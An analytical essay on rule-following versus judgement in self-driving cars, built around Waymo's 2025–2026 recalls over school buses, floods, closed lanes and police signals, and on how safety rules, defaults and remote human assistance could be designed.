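Schauer thought that following a rule could still be best overall, because people who allow themselves exceptions also make exceptions they shouldn't. Suppose stopping is needless in 2% of encounters with a signalling bus. A driver who uses his own judgement recognises 80% of those cases, but also wrongly drives on in 1% of the others. In 1,000 encounters he avoids 16 needless waits and makes about 10 dangerous passes. He is right more often than wrong when he drives on, but a dangerous pass could do so much more harm than a needless wait that he should always stop. Children also need to predict what drivers will do, which is easier if nobody makes exceptions.

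### The school-bus recall

In December 2025 Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles to update their software. Texas officials had said that its cars illegally passed stopped school buses at least 19 times, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls, Updates Software for Over 3000 Vehicles, US Regulator Says* (2025). Waymo explained the fault in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator. According to the filing, the software has features that stop a car from blocking priority vehicles such as buses. While a car waited for a school bus, the software could calculate that the car was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and move it forward.

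These features had existed before without causing the problem. Then a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicted other road users' behaviour, and the system began to identify waiting cars as obstructions. The first event that Waymo traced to the fault happened on 22 September. That day in Atlanta, a Waymo car stopped for a bus and then drove around the front of it, close to pupils getting off, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).

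"Stay stopped for a school bus" and "don't hold up a bus" are both good rules. Waymo's software gave the second priority over the first, and so made an exception to a rule that should have had none. An update reversed the order. The engineers had planned for school buses and for cars that block traffic, but had apparently missed how the two rules would interact after a change elsewhere in the software. Such interactions are hard to check by hand. nuTonomy's engineers thought a full set of driving rules would need about 200 rules, which would make about 19,900 pairs.

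Austin's school district complained of five more violations after a letter of 5 November in which Waymo said that updates were in place, according to the trade magazine School Bus Fleet. Waymo didn't finish installing the update until 17 November, so some of those cars may not have had it yet, but the delay can't explain the incidents in January. In one of them, the car passed the bus because a remote agent had given it a wrong answer. No ranking of the rules would have prevented this, because the car was acting on false information.

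A bystander watching an autonomous car cannot tell whether it is following a bad rule or applying a good rule to wrong facts. Engineers can correct a bad rule by rewriting it, but wrong facts call for better sensors or a better check on the agent.

Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March 2026 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*). This is encouraging, but schools close for the summer, and a violation is cited only if somebody records it. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, points out that most reports came from Austin because its buses carry cameras. Before its November review of the update, NHTSA also asked Waymo about cars that passed a bus just as its arm began to extend, when a child might already be stepping out.

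The case is better evidence about behaviour that a company sets before use, whether in written rules or a trained model, than about written rules alone. Waymo's software relies heavily on models trained on driving data, and it is unclear from the recall report whether engineers wrote the faulty ranking or the software learned it. Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, would expect learned systems to struggle with rare situations that have their own rules, such as a stop sign on a bus, which means something different from one on a post.

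### Floods, closed lanes and police signals

Waymo issued at least four more recalls in 2026 over how its cars handled unusual conditions:

| Recall | Vehicles | What the cars did | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| School buses, December 2025 | 3,067 | Stopped or slowed, then drove on too soon | Software update with a new ranking |
| Flooded roads, May 2026 | 3,791 | Slowed for water but didn't stop | Limits on where and when cars run, pending a full fix |
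| Freeway roadworks, July 2026 | 3,871 | Drove into construction zones at speed | Software update with better recognition and a new ranking |
| Closed freeway lanes, November 2026 | 4,488 | Entered closed lanes and kept driving | No freeway driving, pending a full fix |
| Police signals, November 2026 | 4,488 | Stopped for an officer, then moved off | Software update |

The flood recall is the clearest example of a bad rule, because the software detected the danger but responded wrongly. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), on 20 April an empty car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and carried on.

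Waymo's roadworks recall involved both failures to recognise roadworks and mistakes in weighing them against other hazards. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six cars that failed to recognise ramp closure signs in Phoenix in April and drove past them. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane. Waymo attributed this to putting too much weight on avoiding other hazards, failing to recognise the roadworks, or both. It changed the software in June to address both causes.

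But eight more Waymo cars entered closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo updated the software again on 6 November, but a few days later three cars drove into lanes that workers had closed with cones, according to the recall notice quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). Nobody was hurt. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways from 11 November. A DMV spokesperson quoted in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) said the repeated incursions made the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then suspended its freeway rides nationwide. This was Waymo's second halt in California that year, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter).

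Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that the DMV also cited a car that tried to overtake highway patrol officers during a "traffic break". In a traffic break, a patrol car weaves slowly across all the lanes to hold back traffic while someone clears the road ahead. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, recalls that his first one confused him but he stayed behind the police car. No rule he knew of covered the situation, and common sense was enough. This is a good example of what supporters of case-by-case judgement have in mind, though it is only one driver's story. But five human drivers broke the law at the Austin bus, even though the law there was perfectly clear.

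The police-signal recall followed a collision in which a car had been obeying an officer's directions until something briefly blocked its view, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). The wording of a rule could matter here. "Stop while an officer is signalling you to stop" and "stop until an officer waves you on" have the same effect while the officer is in view, but if a lorry passes between them, a car following the first rule might set off, while a car following the second would wait. In both the school-bus and police-signal recalls, cars that had correctly stopped failed to stay stopped, so rule-writers need to define when a stop ends as carefully as when it begins.

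Hogan raises other cases that a rule-writer would have to settle. The person waving cars through a red light might not be a police officer, or a real officer might direct a robotaxi onto a freeway it isn't allowed to use. California's ban made the second case more likely, since a restriction that solves one problem can conflict with an instruction the car should normally obey.

Driverless cars have had similar trouble at emergency scenes. On 8 July 2026 NHTSA (2026) wrote to developers about cars that had driven into active scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. It told them to focus on the problem immediately, called them to meetings by the end of the month, and threatened enforcement against those who didn't address serious concerns. According to *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers*, the agency is also developing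 performance standards for automated vehicles.

The letter rejected the excuse that emergency scenes are "rare or extreme 'edge cases'". A large fleet will often meet situations that a single driver rarely sees. In October 2025 Waymo's software was driving about two million miles a week. If a person who drives 13,000 miles a year meets some situation once a decade, a fleet driving two million miles a week on similar roads would meet it about 15 times a week, so its engineers can't treat it as unforeseeable for long.

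### The same mistake in every car

Suppose human drivers make the wrong decision in 2% of encounters, at random. Suppose also that the software in a fleet of driverless cars always makes the wrong decision in one type of encounter, which accounts for 2% of the total, and the right decision in all others.

| | Scattered mistakes | Faulty rule |
|---|---|---|
| Expected mistakes in 1,000 encounters | 20 | 20 |
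| Chance of a mistake in the problem type | 2% | 100% |
| Chance of a mistake in any other encounter | 2% | 0% |
| Chance of the same mistake if the encounter is repeated | 2% | 100% |
| Expected mistakes in the next 1,000, after a successful fix | About 20 | 0 |

An inspector who checked 50 random encounters from either group would have about a 64% chance of finding a mistake. But only the software would reliably repeat the mistake, so engineers could change one detail of the scene at a time until they found the cause. Talking to one human driver about one mistake would do little to prevent mistakes in the next thousand encounters. Koopman reports that only 2% of the human drivers caught by Austin's bus cameras offended again, but other drivers keep committing the offence for the first time.

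But until somebody fixes the rule, every car that meets the problem case gets it wrong. The seven cars that drove between cones on one day in May, and the three in November, fit this pattern. Cars drove with the school-bus fault for eight weeks, from the first known event to the end of the update. If the fleet had met 100 school buses a day, and 2% were of the problem type, it would have passed 112 buses of that type in that time.

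The last row of the table also holds only if the fix works. Waymo's roadworks update in June and closed-lane update in November both failed to stop the incursions, perhaps because several faults can make a car drive through a line of cones. An update can also create a fault, as the August 2025 release did. A company can guard against this by replaying every past failure, and many ordinary encounters, before each release.

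A good average safety record can hide poor performance in one type of situation. *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules* (Tsipursky, 2026) cites an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety study in which Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers. Koopman estimates very roughly that Waymo's cars illegally passed school buses perhaps ten times as often as human drivers did. Both could be true, since crash statistics leave out illegal passes in which nobody gets hit. Passengers and most other road users could be safer while children at school bus stops are in more danger.

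### Ranking rules and breaking them

Rankings, like those in nuTonomy's rulebooks, can prevent some of these failures. Waymo's remedies for the school-bus and roadworks faults both included new priorities. But a fixed ranking is also a rule, so it can be over-inclusive. The June update gave construction zones more priority over other freeway hazards. That will usually be right, but if a lorry drops its load in front of a car and the lane behind the cones is empty, driving between the cones may be safest.

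J. Christian Gerdes of Stanford University and colleagues addressed such conflicts in *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022). They start from the duty of care that road users already owe one another. A car should normally obey the traffic code. If it can't both obey the code and avoid a collision, it may break the code, provided it doesn't breach its duty to somebody else. It could cross a solid line to avoid a child who runs into the road, for instance, but not if that meant hitting an oncoming motorcyclist.

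In earlier work, Gerdes and Sarah Thornton separated rules that software should treat as absolute limits from rules that only add a penalty to a route. A car that treats the solid line as an absolute limit will wait behind a broken-down van until somebody tows the van away, while a car that only adds a penalty for crossing the line can go round when the road is clear.

Principles of this kind would have ruled out some of Waymo's failures. A car that passes a school bus to get out of the bus's way isn't avoiding a collision, and it puts children at risk. The car that tried to overtake the patrol officers had no apparent safety reason either. But the principles can't help a car that hasn't recognised the stop arm or the cones. They also depend on a judgement about which risks breach the duty of care, so they are closer to what Kaplow called a standard than to a rule. Before software can use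 them, somebody has to decide how likely a collision must be to justify crossing the line, and how much added risk to the motorcyclist is too much.

### Stopping and standing down

Another reply is to give the car a safe default action for any situation it can't handle. At a school bus, that means staying still. On a freeway, a stationary car may cause a crash, and at a fire it may block an ambulance, which was one of NHTSA's complaints. First responders had to take control of Waymo cars and move them in at least six cases, according to a TechCrunch investigation cited in ZURB's *NHTSA to robotaxi makers*. A company therefore needs a different default for each type of place, and the software has to identify the place correctly before it can choose one.

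A company can also keep its cars away from situations they handle badly, as Waymo did with flood-prone roads and freeways. This works even if the car wouldn't recognise the danger, as long as the company knows where and when it is likely. Austin's school district asked Waymo to stop operating during the hours when school buses run. Koopman says Waymo refused and, as far as he knows, didn't put safety drivers in the cars or use bus-tracking apps to avoid the buses.

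Taking driverless cars off the road can make travel less safe. If people drive themselves on the same journeys and the 68% figure holds for those journeys, they will have about three times as many crashes. This is a good argument against suspending a whole fleet over one fault, but a weaker one against keeping cars off a few streets for two hours a day. Koopman asks what standard a company should use for such decisions and whether outsiders should have a say. A company could answer part of that in advance by publishing how many failures of one type would make it suspend service in the affected conditions.

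### Referring the case to a person

Sending hard cases to a person seems to combine the strengths of rules and judgement, and it can work well, but most of the remaining mistakes may then be human ones. Suppose software makes mistakes in 0.1% of 980 ordinary encounters and would get another 20 hard ones wrong. Alone, it makes about 21 mistakes. If it refers all 20 hard encounters to a person who gets 10% of them wrong, the total falls to about three, two of them made by the person, who sees only one encounter in fifty.

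The 10% figure is invented, but agents probably do worse on referred cases than on ordinary ones, because the scene is ambiguous, they may see it only through a camera, and they have seconds to answer. If they must also weigh one person's safety against another's, two agents may give different answers. A company that refers these cases therefore relies on human judgement where it is probably least reliable.

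A car also has to detect that it needs help. If the software recognises only half of the 20 hard cases, it gets the other ten wrong by itself, and the total number of mistakes rises to about 12 per 1,000 encounters. In this example, halving the agent's error rate would prevent only half a mistake per 1,000 encounters, while raising the share of hard cases recognised from 50% to 75% would prevent 4.5. Waymo mentions no request for help in its account of the flood, although the car had detected the water.

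Hard cases can also arrive together. In December 2025 a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo later said that its cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from a human agent. It said a surge in these requests had caused delays and added to congestion. If 600 cars sent requests at once to 70 agents, who each took 20 seconds to answer, the last car would wait nearly three minutes. A company could avoid most of these delays by writing a rule for dark traffic lights that needs no confirmation.

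Tsipursky argues that remote helpers should have defined powers, that companies should log what they authorise, and that regulators should know how quickly someone can withdraw their authority. Markey (2026) has asked NHTSA to investigate the companies' remote operations.

The wording of the question may be the easiest thing to improve. In Austin, the car could have sent "Is the bus's stop arm still out?", which covers one fact the agent can see, instead of the ambiguous question it sent. The possible answers should be "yes", "no" and "can't tell", and the car should move only after "no". The software should discard the answer if the scene changes before the car sets off.

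When a case involves a moral choice, the company can often make that choice beforehand and ask the agent only for the missing fact. Suppose an ambulance is stuck behind a robotaxi that can make way only by mounting the pavement. If the company asks "Should the car mount the pavement?", the agent has a few seconds to weigh a patient's life against the danger to pedestrians. If the company has already decided that its cars may use an empty pavement to let an ambulance through, it can instead ask "Is anyone on the pavement beside the car?" The agent would still have to judge cases the policy doesn't cover, such as a pavement with one person standing at the far end.
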